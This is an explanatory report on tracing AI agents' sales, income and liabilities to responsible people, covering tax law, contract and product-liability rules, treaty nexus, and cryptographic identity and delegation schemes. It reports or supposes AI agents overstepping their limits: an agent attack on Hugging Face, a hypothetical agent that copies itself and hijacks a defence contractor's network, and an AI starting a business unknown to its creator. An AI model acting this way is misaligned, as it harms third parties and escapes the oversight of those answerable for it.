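# Tracing AI Agents' Income, Transactions and Liabilities to the People and Firms Behind Them

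## What it takes to trace an AI agent's transactions to someone answerable

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying goods or agreeing contracts, with little step-by-step direction from a human. People and firms now use agents to shop, pay for data and computing, and sell small services, in transactions that no human reviews as they happen. A tax authority wants to know whose income these transactions produce, and a customer who loses money through an agent's mistake wants to know whom to sue. Both must trace the agent's actions to a person or firm that the law can hold to account.

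Aranda and Sugimoto (2026) define agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, where the definition appears, is a working paper of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that also sets many international tax standards. The paper distinguishes four levels of autonomy, according to the trade news site PPC Land. At the lowest, the system only recommends and a human decides whether to act. At the second, it proposes an action and goes ahead once a human approves. At the third, it acts unless a human steps in, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. The level matters for tracing because a human's approval of a purchase is itself evidence of who wanted it. An agent that needs no approval may be working from an instruction typed weeks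 earlier, and then the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

An agent's transactions involve several parties, and one company often fills more than one role. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for. The model provider supplies the AI model the agent runs on. The agent host runs the agent's software or gives it its tools and accounts, unless the principal does this alone. When someone has ChatGPT buy a laptop, OpenAI is both model provider and agent host, and the shopper is the principal. A programmer who runs open-source agent software on a home computer has no host, though a model provider may still bill for each request. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, which may be a shop, a private person, or another principal's agent. The deal may go through a marketplace, a site that brings buyers and sellers together and often handles the money. It usually also involves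 a payment firm, such as a bank or a card network.

Each party sees only part of an agent's transaction. The payment firm has the amount and the account holder's name but often no description of the goods. The model provider may hold the model's input and output text but no sign that a sale followed. Only the principal is well placed to see the whole transaction, and a principal who owes tax or damages has a reason not to disclose it. Nearly everywhere, the law treats the agent as unable to own or owe anything, so one of the other parties has to answer for the transaction.

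### What agents buy and sell today

The measured amounts are small. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Over the same shopping days in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much. Agents' orders are growing fast, though. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers only merchants in that fraud-prevention company's network, puts them at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, but the multiple is that large mostly because there were so few orders a year before. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Agents also make tiny purchases from other machines through x402, a protocol that lets a website quote a price and an agent's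 wallet pay it in cryptocurrency. Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026) reports that the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on one blockchain, Base. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) includes other blockchains and counts over 165 million payments worth more than $50 million, or about 30 cents each. About 87% of the payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. Agents most often paid to use an AI model, and after that for data and search. Much less is known about what anyone earns this way. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026), from a little-known tracking site, ties only about $32,900 of payments on Base over 30 days to sellers among the 1,521 in its catalogue. That sum is a minimum, and the sellers may not be agents themselves.

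Forecasts are far higher than this, and many of the headline figures measure something other than purchases by agents. The market-research firm EMARKETER expected AI platforms to account for $20.9 billion of retail e-commerce in 2026, or 1.5% of the total. The software company Salesforce forecast $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales for Cyber Week, the days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, in a release reprinted in The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). The State of AI Report notes that Salesforce had credited AI and agents with influencing about 20% of global online sales, or $262 billion, during the 2025 holidays. That can include sales to shoppers who ask a chatbot for gift ideas and then buy in the ordinary way. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American shops rose 91% from a year earlier, but that figure counts people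 who clicked on a link. By Adobe's count, Americans spent $48.6 billion online over the five days, so $20 million is tiny by comparison. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a prediction by the consultancy McKinsey that agents could create $2.9 trillion in economic value in the United States by 2030.

The reasons to design a new reporting system now are that agents' orders are growing fast and that the very small payments, already more than 165 million, are too numerous for tax inspectors to examine one at a time. The sums involved today would hardly justify such a system by themselves.

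### From an act to an assessment or a claim

When OpenAI's agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for developers, the trail eventually led back to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues warn that later trails may lead nowhere. A malicious operator could cover its tracks, or an agent with no principal at all could run on poorly monitored machines, and the injured party would then have no recourse. Tracing an ordinary sale takes the same kind of trail, and it has five links:

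1. Something shows which agent placed the order, made the promise or sent the goods.
2. Someone has verified on whose behalf that agent acts.
3. A lasting record shows what changed hands, when, and for how much.
4. Whoever holds the record reports what matters in it to the authorities, routinely or on demand.
5. A tax authority turns the report into a tax assessment for a particular taxpayer, or an injured party turns it into a legal claim against a particular defendant, and somebody pays.

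Suppose a man in Porto has an agent that buys used e-bike batteries and resells them online, and one battery catches fire in a customer's garage. The customer wants €6,000 for the damage. The tax authority would also claim tax on the profit if it knew about the business.

Tracing can fail at the first step. The customer has a chat thread and an account name, but the account belongs to a service from which thousands of agents trade, and nothing marks which of them sold the battery. A shop can have a similar problem when an agent buys through its ordinary web pages, filling in the forms as a shopper would. The shop has a buyer's name and card, but may have no sign that software did the buying. According to Forter, 80% of agents' orders went through ordinary pages in the last week of November 2026, and only 20% through protocols made for agents. The ordinary pages' share was 15% in early September,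 before Forter first detected orders from Meta's agent Muse. Agents' operators also have a motive to let them pass for people, because some large platforms, including Shopify and Amazon, have begun to resist outside agents, as EMARKETER observes. Agents are also easy to copy, and a mark shared by a hundred copies would narrow the search but not show which copy made the trade.

Even if the battery seller's agent has its own identifier, the customer may be able to trace it only to a throwaway email address or a wallet. In an x402 payment, as FintecDaily describes it, the website answers a request with a price and a payment address, the agent's wallet signs the payment, the blockchain settles it, and the agent gets access. Nobody opens an account, and no human approves anything. The website ends up with a wallet address but not the name of the wallet's owner.

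Suppose the customer does learn the man's name, but he denies having sold that battery. The agent host deleted its logs after 30 days, and the chat thread gives no serial number. Or suppose the logs survive, but the host has no duty to show them to anyone. Then the tax authority never learns of the business, and the customer must persuade a court to order disclosure, which may cost more than the garage.

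A marketplace may send the tax authority a report with a misspelt name and no tax number, leaving the authority unable to tell which taxpayer it concerns. A customer who wins in court can still recover almost nothing if the man who ran the business has left the country and its only asset is a wallet containing €40.

Tracing depends on every link, so improving one achieves little while another is broken. Most new proposals for agents (identifiers, registers, logs) deal with the early links, while governments' existing expertise is mostly in the last ones, receiving reports and sending bills. Both ends could be built well while links between them are still missing.

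### What a tax authority needs and what an injured customer needs

Collecting tax and compensating harm require different information from the same trail. For income tax, the authority needs to know how much a taxpayer received from all sources over the year, less deductible costs. For a sales tax or VAT, it may also need to know where the customers are. It has little need to know which agent did which job or what instructions the agent had. It does need records of the thousands of routine sales in which nothing went wrong. Nobody complains when income goes undeclared, so this information has to reach the authority without its asking.

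A claim for harm begins with a complaint about one act, so totals are useless. The injured customer needs to know what the agent did, what limits its principal had set, and whether the fault lay in the model or in the tools the host supplied. The customer may need this information years later. Most such disputes will involve less serious harm than a fire, such as a bad purchase. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes an exercise in which the card network Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase, or even a suggestion, that suited the shopper. More parties could be liable for a bad purchase than could owe the tax on it, since a claim could also reach the host or the model provider.

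A system built for one of these aims can therefore do very little for the other. Hadfield and colleagues propose, among other things, that a neutral third party hold sensitive data about agents and their principals and disclose it through due process of law if an agent causes harm. That would help the customer with the burnt garage, but it would not by itself give a tax authority any information about an agent that earns a substantial income and harms nobody. Likewise, a yearly total for the battery seller does not show who sold a particular battery. Sending the authorities every log of every agent is an unattractive remedy because it would give the tax authority a great deal of private detail it has no use for.

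Tax authorities faced undeclared income long before AI agents existed, and for wages they largely solved the problem through third-party reporting, which means getting the information from someone other than the taxpayer. An employer files an information return, a form or data file showing what each worker received. The employer usually also withholds tax, deducting it from the worker's pay and sending it to the state. The return identifies the worker by taxpayer identification number (TIN), which is more reliable than a name because people share, change and misspell names. A computer uses the TIN to match the return with the taxpayer's own declaration and checks for discrepancies. If a delivery platform reports €11,400 for a courier who declared €9,000, the authority can send a letter about the missing €2,400 before any inspector has opened the file.

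Third-party reporting and withholding work only if there is a third party with the right facts. Tax authorities can match only income that somebody reported, and a return with a wrong or missing TIN may match nobody or the wrong person. To withhold tax, the payer must also know whether a payment is taxable and how much to deduct, and a two-cent payment to an anonymous wallet does not provide either fact. A platform can report what a seller received but cannot see what the seller spent elsewhere, so the tax authority starts with the taxpayer's own account of those expenses.

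### A translator's agent

A sole trader (a self-employed person without a company) might have an agent that sells translations. The agent does 8,000 jobs a year at €5 each and takes in €40,000. Most customers pay through a marketplace, others pay by card on the trader's own website, and the rest pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value tracks that of an ordinary currency. The stablecoins go to a self-custody wallet, meaning that the trader or the agent holds the keys and no company does. The business has costs of €12,000, including the AI model and work that the agent buys from other people's agents.

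| | Jobs | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales through the marketplace | 5,000 | €25,000 |
| Card sales on the trader's own site | 2,000 | €10,000 |
| Stablecoin sales to the self-custody wallet | 1,000 | €5,000 |
| **All sales** | **8,000** | **€40,000** |
| Cost: the model provider | | €9,000 |
| Cost: other people's agents | | €3,000 |
| **All costs** | | **€12,000** |

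## Who owes the tax and who is liable when an agent acts

The translator in the example owes income tax on the €28,000 left after costs. The agent owes nothing, even though it found the customers, did the work and took the payments, because income tax applies to people and to the kinds of organisation that a statute names. The legal scholar Assaf Harpaz writes in an abstract on TaxProf Blog (*Harpaz Presents “Taxing AI” at Mizzou Law Tax Policy Colloquium*, 2025) that even the most advanced AI models fall outside US income tax because they are neither individuals nor business entities.

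### Income goes to whoever owns the business

Two US Supreme Court cases settled the main principle. In *Lucas v. Earl* (1930), a man had agreed to give his wife half of everything he earned, and the Court held that he owed tax on all of it. In *Helvering v. Horst* (1940), a father kept some bonds but gave his son the interest coupons, and the Court held that the father owed tax on the interest. A person who earns income from work or property therefore cannot shift the tax by having the money paid to someone else. An AI agent is property that its principal puts to work, so its earnings are the principal's income. Other countries' statutes mostly reach the same result by taxing whoever carries on the business.

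The law is therefore easy to apply when an owner runs the agent. The whole €28,000 is the translator's profit, even if the stablecoins never leave the agent's wallet and the agent spends them on computing. Proving this is harder. An American tax assessment normally stands unless the taxpayer disproves it, but some courts require supporting evidence when the tax authority alleges income that appears in no records. In *Weimerskirch v. Commissioner* (1979), a federal appeals court rejected an assessment on alleged heroin sales because the authority had offered no evidence connecting the taxpayer to any. An inspector who finds a wallet with many transactions may likewise need evidence connecting the translator to it before sending a tax bill.

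When an agent is rented, who owes the tax depends more on the contract than on the technology. Suppose the translator rents the agent from a host that keeps €10,000 of the €40,000 in sales. If the translator is the seller, the translator has receipts of €40,000 and deducts the host's €10,000 as a cost. If the host is the seller and pays the translator €30,000 for a client list and a glossary of technical terms, the host has receipts of €40,000 and the translator has €30,000. The total to tax is the same, but the receipts are split differently, perhaps between countries, and a different party has to charge VAT. A payment firm might also report €40,000 for a translator who has correctly declared €30,000. An inspector can tell the two arrangements apart only by reading the contract and finding out whose name the customers see, who sets the prices and who pays the refunds. If the host and the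 translator run the business jointly and split its profits, they may have formed a partnership without meaning to, and each then owes tax on a share.

Agents also hire other principals' agents. The translator's agent spent €3,000 on such agents, for example for proofreading, and that money is income for their principals. If the proofreading agents spent €500 of it on other agents, the customers' €40,000 would be split into €28,000 for the translator, €9,000 for the model provider, €2,500 for the proofreading agents' principals and €500 for the principals of the agents they hired, before any other costs. The translator deducts the €3,000 whether or not its recipients declare it, so the state loses tax if it cannot find them.

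Germany has an old remedy for this in section 160 of its general tax code, which lets the tax office require a business to name exactly whom it paid. If the business does not, it normally loses the deduction. Without the deduction, the translator would owe tax on €31,000. The state would be collecting from the wrong person, but the translator would have a good reason to hire only agents whose principals give their names. An inspector would still have to check whether the translator's agent had started a copy of itself and made some of the payments to that copy. Nobody would have earned anything from those payments, since both agents belong to the translator.

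Some scholars would rather tax the agent itself. Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025), in *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the law make autonomous AI programs legal persons and require or encourage their corporate owners to put each one in a separate company. The state would tax that company at a rate that depends on how much harm the program does. They have programs like ChatGPT in mind and work through two examples of harm, copyright infringement and defamatory falsehoods. Eyal (2026), in *Eyal Reviews Harpaz's Taxing AI*, explains that Harpaz considers such schemes impractical in the near term. Legislators would have to decide which systems qualify and how to tax them, and people would still bear the tax in the end. A separate company would at least give the tax authority an entity to bill, but the scheme would do little about evaders, who would not register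 one.

### Contracts that an agent makes

A contract traditionally needs two parties who intend to make it, but an agent's principal may not know that the agent has placed an order. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. It also allows a program and a human to form one. A principal who never saw the order must therefore pay for it like any other buyer.

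Section 14 does not settle whose program it was. Under section 9 of the same act, an electronic record binds a person if it was that person's act, and the claimant can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure works well. A shop that received an order through a customer's password-protected account has good initial evidence, while a website that knows only the address of the wallet that paid has very little.

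The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has since adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, written with AI in mind. It extends to machine-to-machine transactions, according to the UN Information Service (2024). Its definition of an automated system covers any computer system that can act without human review, including one that can produce different results from the same input (UNCITRAL, 2024). Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to whoever used the system to take that action, usually the principal and not the host.

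Under Article 8 of the model law, the other party to a transaction cannot rely on an agent's action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. If an agent shopping for one family orders 400 laptops, the shop probably cannot hold the family to the order. If the agent orders one laptop of the wrong model, the family probably has to pay for it or use whatever right of return it has. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it, and even then the claimant has to show who was using the agent.

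Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem with simpler software in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had left its order book almost empty. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its software to quote a fallback price in such conditions, and the software sold ether for about 250 times its market price in bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the court held that it had broken its contract with B2C2 and was liable in damages. To escape the trades on the ground of mistake, Quoine would have had to prove that B2C2's programmer knew, when writing the program or at any time up to the trades, that the program would deal only with people who were making a mistake. The majority looked at the programmer's knowledge because the software was deterministic and did only what he had programmed it to do. That reasoning is a poor fit for an agent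 built on a language model, because there may be no one who wrote the price or the rule that produced it. The UNCITRAL approach seems better suited to such agents because it depends on what the parties could expect rather than on what a programmer knew.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow this. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected the idea and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was false and careless, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. He had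 a screenshot of the conversation and knew whom to sue because the chatbot was on Air Canada's own website. A customer of an unknown trader's agent may have a screenshot but no way to identify the defendant.

Attribution becomes harder to prove when several agents take part in the same deal. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight should shift to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools, because interactions between agents create distinct risks there. A record from that layer could also help a court work out which principal's agent agreed to what.

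### Damage that an agent does

Someone who has no contract with an agent's principal will usually have to sue for negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant took too little care in building, configuring or supervising the agent, and that this caused the damage. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that the owner is responsible whether courts regard an autonomous program as the owner's tool or as something closer to an employee. Fagan suggests that if careful programming could not have prevented the damage, courts could apply strict liability, under which the owner pays without proof of fault.

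California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute's wording can cover model providers, hosts and principals, so a claimant who cannot find the principal may sue the host or the model provider. The claimant must still prove the ordinary elements of the case against them, and they may still argue that something else caused the damage, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others share the blame.

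The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for some kinds of harm without proof of fault. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive applies to products that come on to the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that supplied a defective component, such as an AI model, can also be liable. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a shopper whose agent buys an overpriced television has to rely on contract or national negligence law.

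The directive's rules on evidence matter most for tracing. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with limits to protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer that keeps no logs therefore risks one of these presumptions. But the duty to disclose falls on a defendant, so it helps only a claimant who already knows whom to sue.

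Another rule in the directive helps claimants find that defendant. If a claimant cannot identify a responsible firm in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request. Online marketplaces can face the same duty where they appear to consumers to be the seller. In the burnt-garage case, the customer in Porto could use such a rule against the man who resold the battery. A used battery first sold before 9 December 2026 still falls under the 1985 directive, which similarly makes sellers either name their supplier or pay the claim themselves, but does not include the new duty to disclose evidence.

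### Profits from customers abroad

A principal can be easy to identify and still owe no income tax in the country where its agent does business. Most tax treaties follow the OECD's Model Tax Convention, under which a firm's home country taxes its business profits. Another country may tax them only if the firm has a permanent establishment there, which typically requires physical presence, as *Global Tax Wars in the Digital Era* (2025) explains. Under Article 5 of the convention, the two main kinds of permanent establishment are a fixed place through which the firm carries on business, such as an office or a factory, and a dependent agent that acts for the firm. "Agent" here has the older legal meaning of a human or a company that regularly concludes contracts for the firm, or plays the principal role in bringing about contracts that the firm then routinely accepts.

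Suppose an Irish company's AI agent runs on a server in Finland and sells €2 million of translations a year to customers in Germany, where the company has no staff or premises. Software is not a place, and the OECD's official commentary has long taken the view that a website cannot by itself be a permanent establishment. A server can be one, even with nobody working there, if the company owns or rents it and runs an essential part of its business on it. Paying a cloud provider to host the software does not normally meet that condition. Finland might therefore tax some of the profit if the company rents its own server there, although the company could avoid this by moving the software. Germany has no fixed place of business on which to base a tax claim, even though all the customers are there.

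The dependent-agent test looks more promising, because the software agrees hundreds of contracts a day in Germany, which is the activity the clause describes. But the clause applies only to a "person", which the convention defines to include individuals, companies and other bodies of persons. Under the commentary, a website cannot be a dependent agent because it is not a person, and the same reasoning seems to exclude an AI agent. Nyamongo, in *Rethinking the Nexus Rules in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Driven Business Models*, traces the difficulty to rules based on the assumption of human activity in a particular territory, which does not hold for autonomous AI. The OECD added substantially to the commentary on Article 5 in November 2025, but the additions that EY (2026) describes concern where individuals work.

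Even where a server counts as a permanent establishment, states may disagree about what to tax. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Unstaffed PEs* (Blumers and Kahle, 2025), Germany assigns the profit of an establishment without staff to the place where the people in charge of it live, while the other OECD countries tax it where the establishment is. As a result, the same profit can be taxed by two countries or by neither.

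In two articles published a week apart in Tax Notes International (2026), Lucas Gribinski argued that Article 5 fails when applied to autonomous AI and that existing reforms also fall short. Also in 2026, Lucas de Lima Carvalho considered whether agentic AI could itself be treated as a permanent establishment. If Article 5 cannot apply to software, countries have to renegotiate their treaties or find a tax that the treaties do not cover. If an agent can count as a permanent establishment, countries could use their existing treaties, but they would need rules for how much of the firm's profit the agent earns and where it is located, since the same agent might serve customers in 30 countries from one data centre.

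Avi-Yonah and colleagues would give the right to tax an autonomous AI's profits to the countries where its users are, since its programmers, servers and users may all be in different places. They argue that a new tax on a new kind of legal person would fall outside the existing limits on taxing multinational companies. That is doubtful, because the OECD's model treaty also covers later taxes substantially similar to the ones it lists, and a tax on an AI company's profits looks similar to one on any other company's profits. Taxing by users' location would also require someone to record where the users are, which may not be possible when an agent sells to anonymous wallets.

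### Agents whose owner renounces or hides them

The rules so far all assume that somebody owns the agent. In a 2023 Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted, the economist Tyler Cowen described how an owner might try to escape them. The owner invests in an agent, deducts the cost as a business expense, and then renounces ownership or sells the agent to a shell company. The agent still does what the former owner wants, and nobody pays tax on its work. Agents that create more agents would make ownership even easier to disclaim, and Cowen thought that in many cases there would be no human or corporate owner. He also pointed out that the scheme gets more attractive as developers get better at making AI do what people want, because an abandoned agent would stay useful to its former owner.

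Some of this threatens tax revenue less than it appears to. A firm that gets its bookkeeping free has no bookkeeping cost to deduct, so its taxable profit rises by the amount it saves. The loss to the state is clearest when the agent sells to outsiders. An owner who renounces an agent but keeps control of it may still owe the tax. In *Helvering v. Clifford* (1940), a man had put securities in trust for his wife for five years while keeping control of them, and the Supreme Court taxed him on the income as if he still owned them. A trader whose "abandoned" agent still follows the trader's instructions is in much the same position. The tax authority must still find out that the trader is giving the instructions, so a tax evader will do better to hide ownership than to renounce it.

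Fagan's article, partly a reply to Cowen, applies the property doctrine of accession to agents with a known creator. Under this doctrine, something new belongs to the owner of the thing it is most closely connected with, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Fagan imagines a company, Parent, Inc., that builds an AI to find gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the AI sets up a business that sells medical diagnostic software based on its discoveries. Fagan would assign both the profits and the liabilities to Parent, because the business could not exist without Parent's original work and because companies would invest less in such systems if they could not keep what the systems produce. Fagan concedes that the business's separateness could be a reason to treat it as independent, but gives more weight to having a responsible party with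 a reason to invest in it. Under this rule, nobody could avoid tax merely because an agent had created another agent without instructions.

If nobody can trace the creator, Fagan would assign ownership of the agent according to where it is running. An agent on a private server would belong to the server's owner, since it probably came from there and the owner can at least switch the machine off. An agent on a large cloud service would belong to whoever captures it first, as a wild animal once belonged to the hunter who caught it. Capture would mean gaining decrypted access to the code, which is easy to verify, though legislators would have to relax the laws against hacking. Where capture costs more than the agent is worth, governments or charities could pay a bounty. Fagan rejects automatic state ownership, arguing that the state gains nothing until somebody has secured the agent.

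The capture rule has serious problems as a way of collecting tax. Fagan treats decryption as a matter of skill and computing power, but nobody can break good modern encryption by brute force at any realistic price. A captor would need the key or access to the machine while the agent was running. The hidden owner already has the key, so they could win any race to claim the agent and perhaps collect the bounty too. Capturing one copy might also leave others running, and the captor might get the code without the keys to the wallet that holds the money. For most agents, the tax would not justify the effort. An agent that makes €300 a year might owe €75, which would not pay for a day of a specialist's time.

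If the captor takes on the agent's unpaid tax and damages, nobody will want to capture an agent that has done serious harm. If the captor does not take on these debts, the previous owner's creditors gain nothing, and a customer whose garage burned still has to find the man who sold the battery. The rule might bring an abandoned but profitable agent back into the tax system from the day of its capture, but it cannot recover what the missing owner already owed.

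Fagan's alternative of legal personhood for the agent does not solve this problem. As Fagan recognises, an agent that owed tax could create untraceable agents and hide its income with them. Cloud companies are better placed than any bounty hunter to act against a hidden agent, because they can usually stop the machine it runs on and they bill someone for that machine. Fagan gives them no special claim to ownership, however, because they have no more reason than anyone else to improve the code.

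## Linking an agent to a responsible person

The law nearly always holds some person or firm responsible for what an agent does, but the customer with the burnt garage still has only a chat thread and an account name to identify them. In most proposals for tracing an agent to a person, the agent signs its actions with a cryptographic key, and a trusted body records whose agent holds that key.

### From an identity check to a signed order

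A key pair consists of two matching numbers. The agent signs messages with the private key, which stays secret. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. For the translator's agent, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The translator proves their identity to a registry, a bank or another body that others trust, for example with a passport.
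2. The agent's software creates a key pair and stores the private key where the agent runs.
3. The registry sends the agent a random number to sign, to make sure that it holds the private key, and asks the translator to confirm that the agent is theirs. It then issues a signed credential that binds the public key to the translator's verified record.
4. The translator signs a delegation credential. It allows the agent to sell translations for up to €200 each and to spend up to €300 a month on other agents until 31 December.
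5. When the agent accepts a job, it signs the order, including the price and the date.
6. The customer's software checks the signature, the registry's credential and the agent's limits.
7. If the key leaks or the translator retires the agent, the registry puts the credential on a published list of cancelled ones, and any later check fails.

To trace a disputed job, somebody follows the signed order back to the public key, then the key to the registry's record of the translator. Anyone can create a key pair in a fraction of a second, so without the identity check and the binding, a valid signature shows only that the same unknown party has signed again.

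Many schemes build these steps from two web standards, which Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*. A decentralised identifier is an address made from a public key, and whoever has the private key can prove ownership of it without asking a central authority. A verifiable credential is a signed claim about the owner, who can show it to others. Ramil and colleagues prefer such identifiers to ordinary account names because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed, on platforms that share no registrar. But people can create an identifier without proving who they are, so it is linked to a real person's name only through a credential from a body that has checked that name.

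Binding links an agent to the person responsible for it, while delegation defines what the agent may do. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that a service can identify exactly which software is making a request and still be unable to determine whether to allow it. An agent can also prove its authority without naming the person who granted it. Proof of authority is enough for most shops, but a court or a tax authority needs the binding.

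The delegation credential can also matter in court. If the family's agent had shown the shop a credential with a €1,500 limit, the shop could hardly argue under the UN model law that it had no reason to doubt the order for 400 laptops.

A signature shows that somebody used the key, but not that the translator wanted the job. A thief who copies the key can sell in the translator's name until the translator notices and the registry revokes the credential. Even then, a customer who doesn't check whether the credential has been revoked may accept the thief's offer. The tax authority might later receive reports of income that the translator never received.

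### Early proposals and current systems

In 2024, Alan Chan and co-authors proposed IDs for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session, so that people dealing with an instance could look up information about it. In 2025, Tobin South and co-authors proposed authenticated delegation. They extended OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with Google" buttons, so that an agent could carry its own credentials and a third party could verify who had delegated what to it.

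Companies have since turned these ideas into products. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems from vendors such as Okta and Ping Identity that register every agent and tie it to a verified human or organisation. Common standards are less developed. According to Flanagan, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed how to identify agents at its San Francisco meeting, in two working groups and an exploratory session on tracing delegated actions. In August, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, still listed agent identity standards among the gaps in the necessary infrastructure.

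China has moved faster. In June 2026 its standards agency released the GB/Z 185-2026 series, seven guidance documents on how agents connect to each other. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that the series is partly meant to improve traceability, and that China is filling a gap in international consensus on managing agents' identities. *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (Wang and Xia, 2026) reports that the organisers had given out more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries by late July. China has built a separate national system that binds agents to verified people.

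### Copies, and two meanings of identity

Unlike a person, who has one body and usually one name for life, an agent can become fifty agents in a second, and two agents can merge their memories and continue as one.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, speed up his home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works with a cluster of small open-source agents that probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the route.

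Arbel and colleagues separate the problem of thin identity, which connects an AI's action to the human principal behind it, from that of thick identity, which distinguishes one AI agent from another. Under thick identity, a collection of copies and programs that pursues the same coherent goals counts as one agent. Thick identity is much harder to establish. Copies of one model may have different instructions and memories, while agents built on different companies' models may work towards a single goal. An agent may also continue while its owner replaces its model, instructions and memory one after another. Since nobody can yet read an AI's goals from its internal numbers, observers have to infer them from its behaviour.

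Even thin identity is harder to establish for agents than for people. Arbel and colleagues observe that starting another copy of an agent is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity. Everyone who uses an agent also risks some liability, and so has a reason to want its actions to be hard to trace.

A tax authority needs to know whom an agent works for, but it doesn't need to tell the agent's copies apart. The translator owes tax on €28,000 whether one agent did the 8,000 jobs or 300 copies shared them, as long as every copy can be traced to the translator. Copying causes problems when ownership changes. If the translator sells a copy to a friend and both copies keep the same key, two people's income appears under one identifier. Merging agents that belong to different traders also combines their income, so the tax authority would need to know each trader's share. Hadfield and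 colleagues want identification protocols to record which agents came from which others, and to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as 20 years.

Compensation also depends mainly on thin identity, because an injured customer needs a defendant with money. Arbel and colleagues argue that this leaves out much of what liability is for. A careful principal often cannot foresee or prevent what an agent does, and in those cases they want the law to penalise the AI itself, just as it punishes employees who commit crimes, along with any employer at fault. But they argue that a penalty on the wrong set of AI programs would be useless, in the same way that always blaming Anna for what her twin Betty does will never change Betty's behaviour if Betty does not care about Anna.

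The argument assumes that agents respond to legal penalties and have something to lose. Agents own nothing, which is why Arbel and colleagues combine thick identity with a proposal for companies that AIs would run. Until such companies exist, ordinary lawsuits need something less than thick identity. The court has to know which running instance of the software acted to work out who was at fault. Flanagan notes that existing login standards have often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Giving each instance its own key would fix that without anyone having to decide what the AI's goals are.

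Ramil and colleagues propose a partial version of thick identity. They would give each agent a key, a time-limited delegation, and fingerprints of its model and of its behaviour over time. The fingerprints are meant to catch people who register one model and secretly run another. The model fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's file. Every copy of the model has the same code, so the code cannot show which copy made a trade. Someone who rents a model such as Claude cannot compute the code, because the provider keeps the file secret.

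### Naming the principal openly

He and colleagues argue that monitoring agents, rating them and restricting them in advance are useful, but don't give an injured person someone to sue. That requires a reliable way to trace an action to a specific legal person. Designers disagree about who should be able to do the tracing.

The simplest design puts the principal's name in the credential or in a public directory. Anyone who deals with the agent can then read the name without a court order or a request to a registry. The customer in Porto could have sued straight away, and a business that hired the agent could have given a German tax inspector the name that section 160 requires.

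In the commercial systems that He and colleagues describe, the vendor vouches for the owner's identity, so the name is only as reliable as the vendor's checks. Often only the business running the platform receives the name, though some "Know Your Agent" schemes publish the owner's identity along with the agent's track record.

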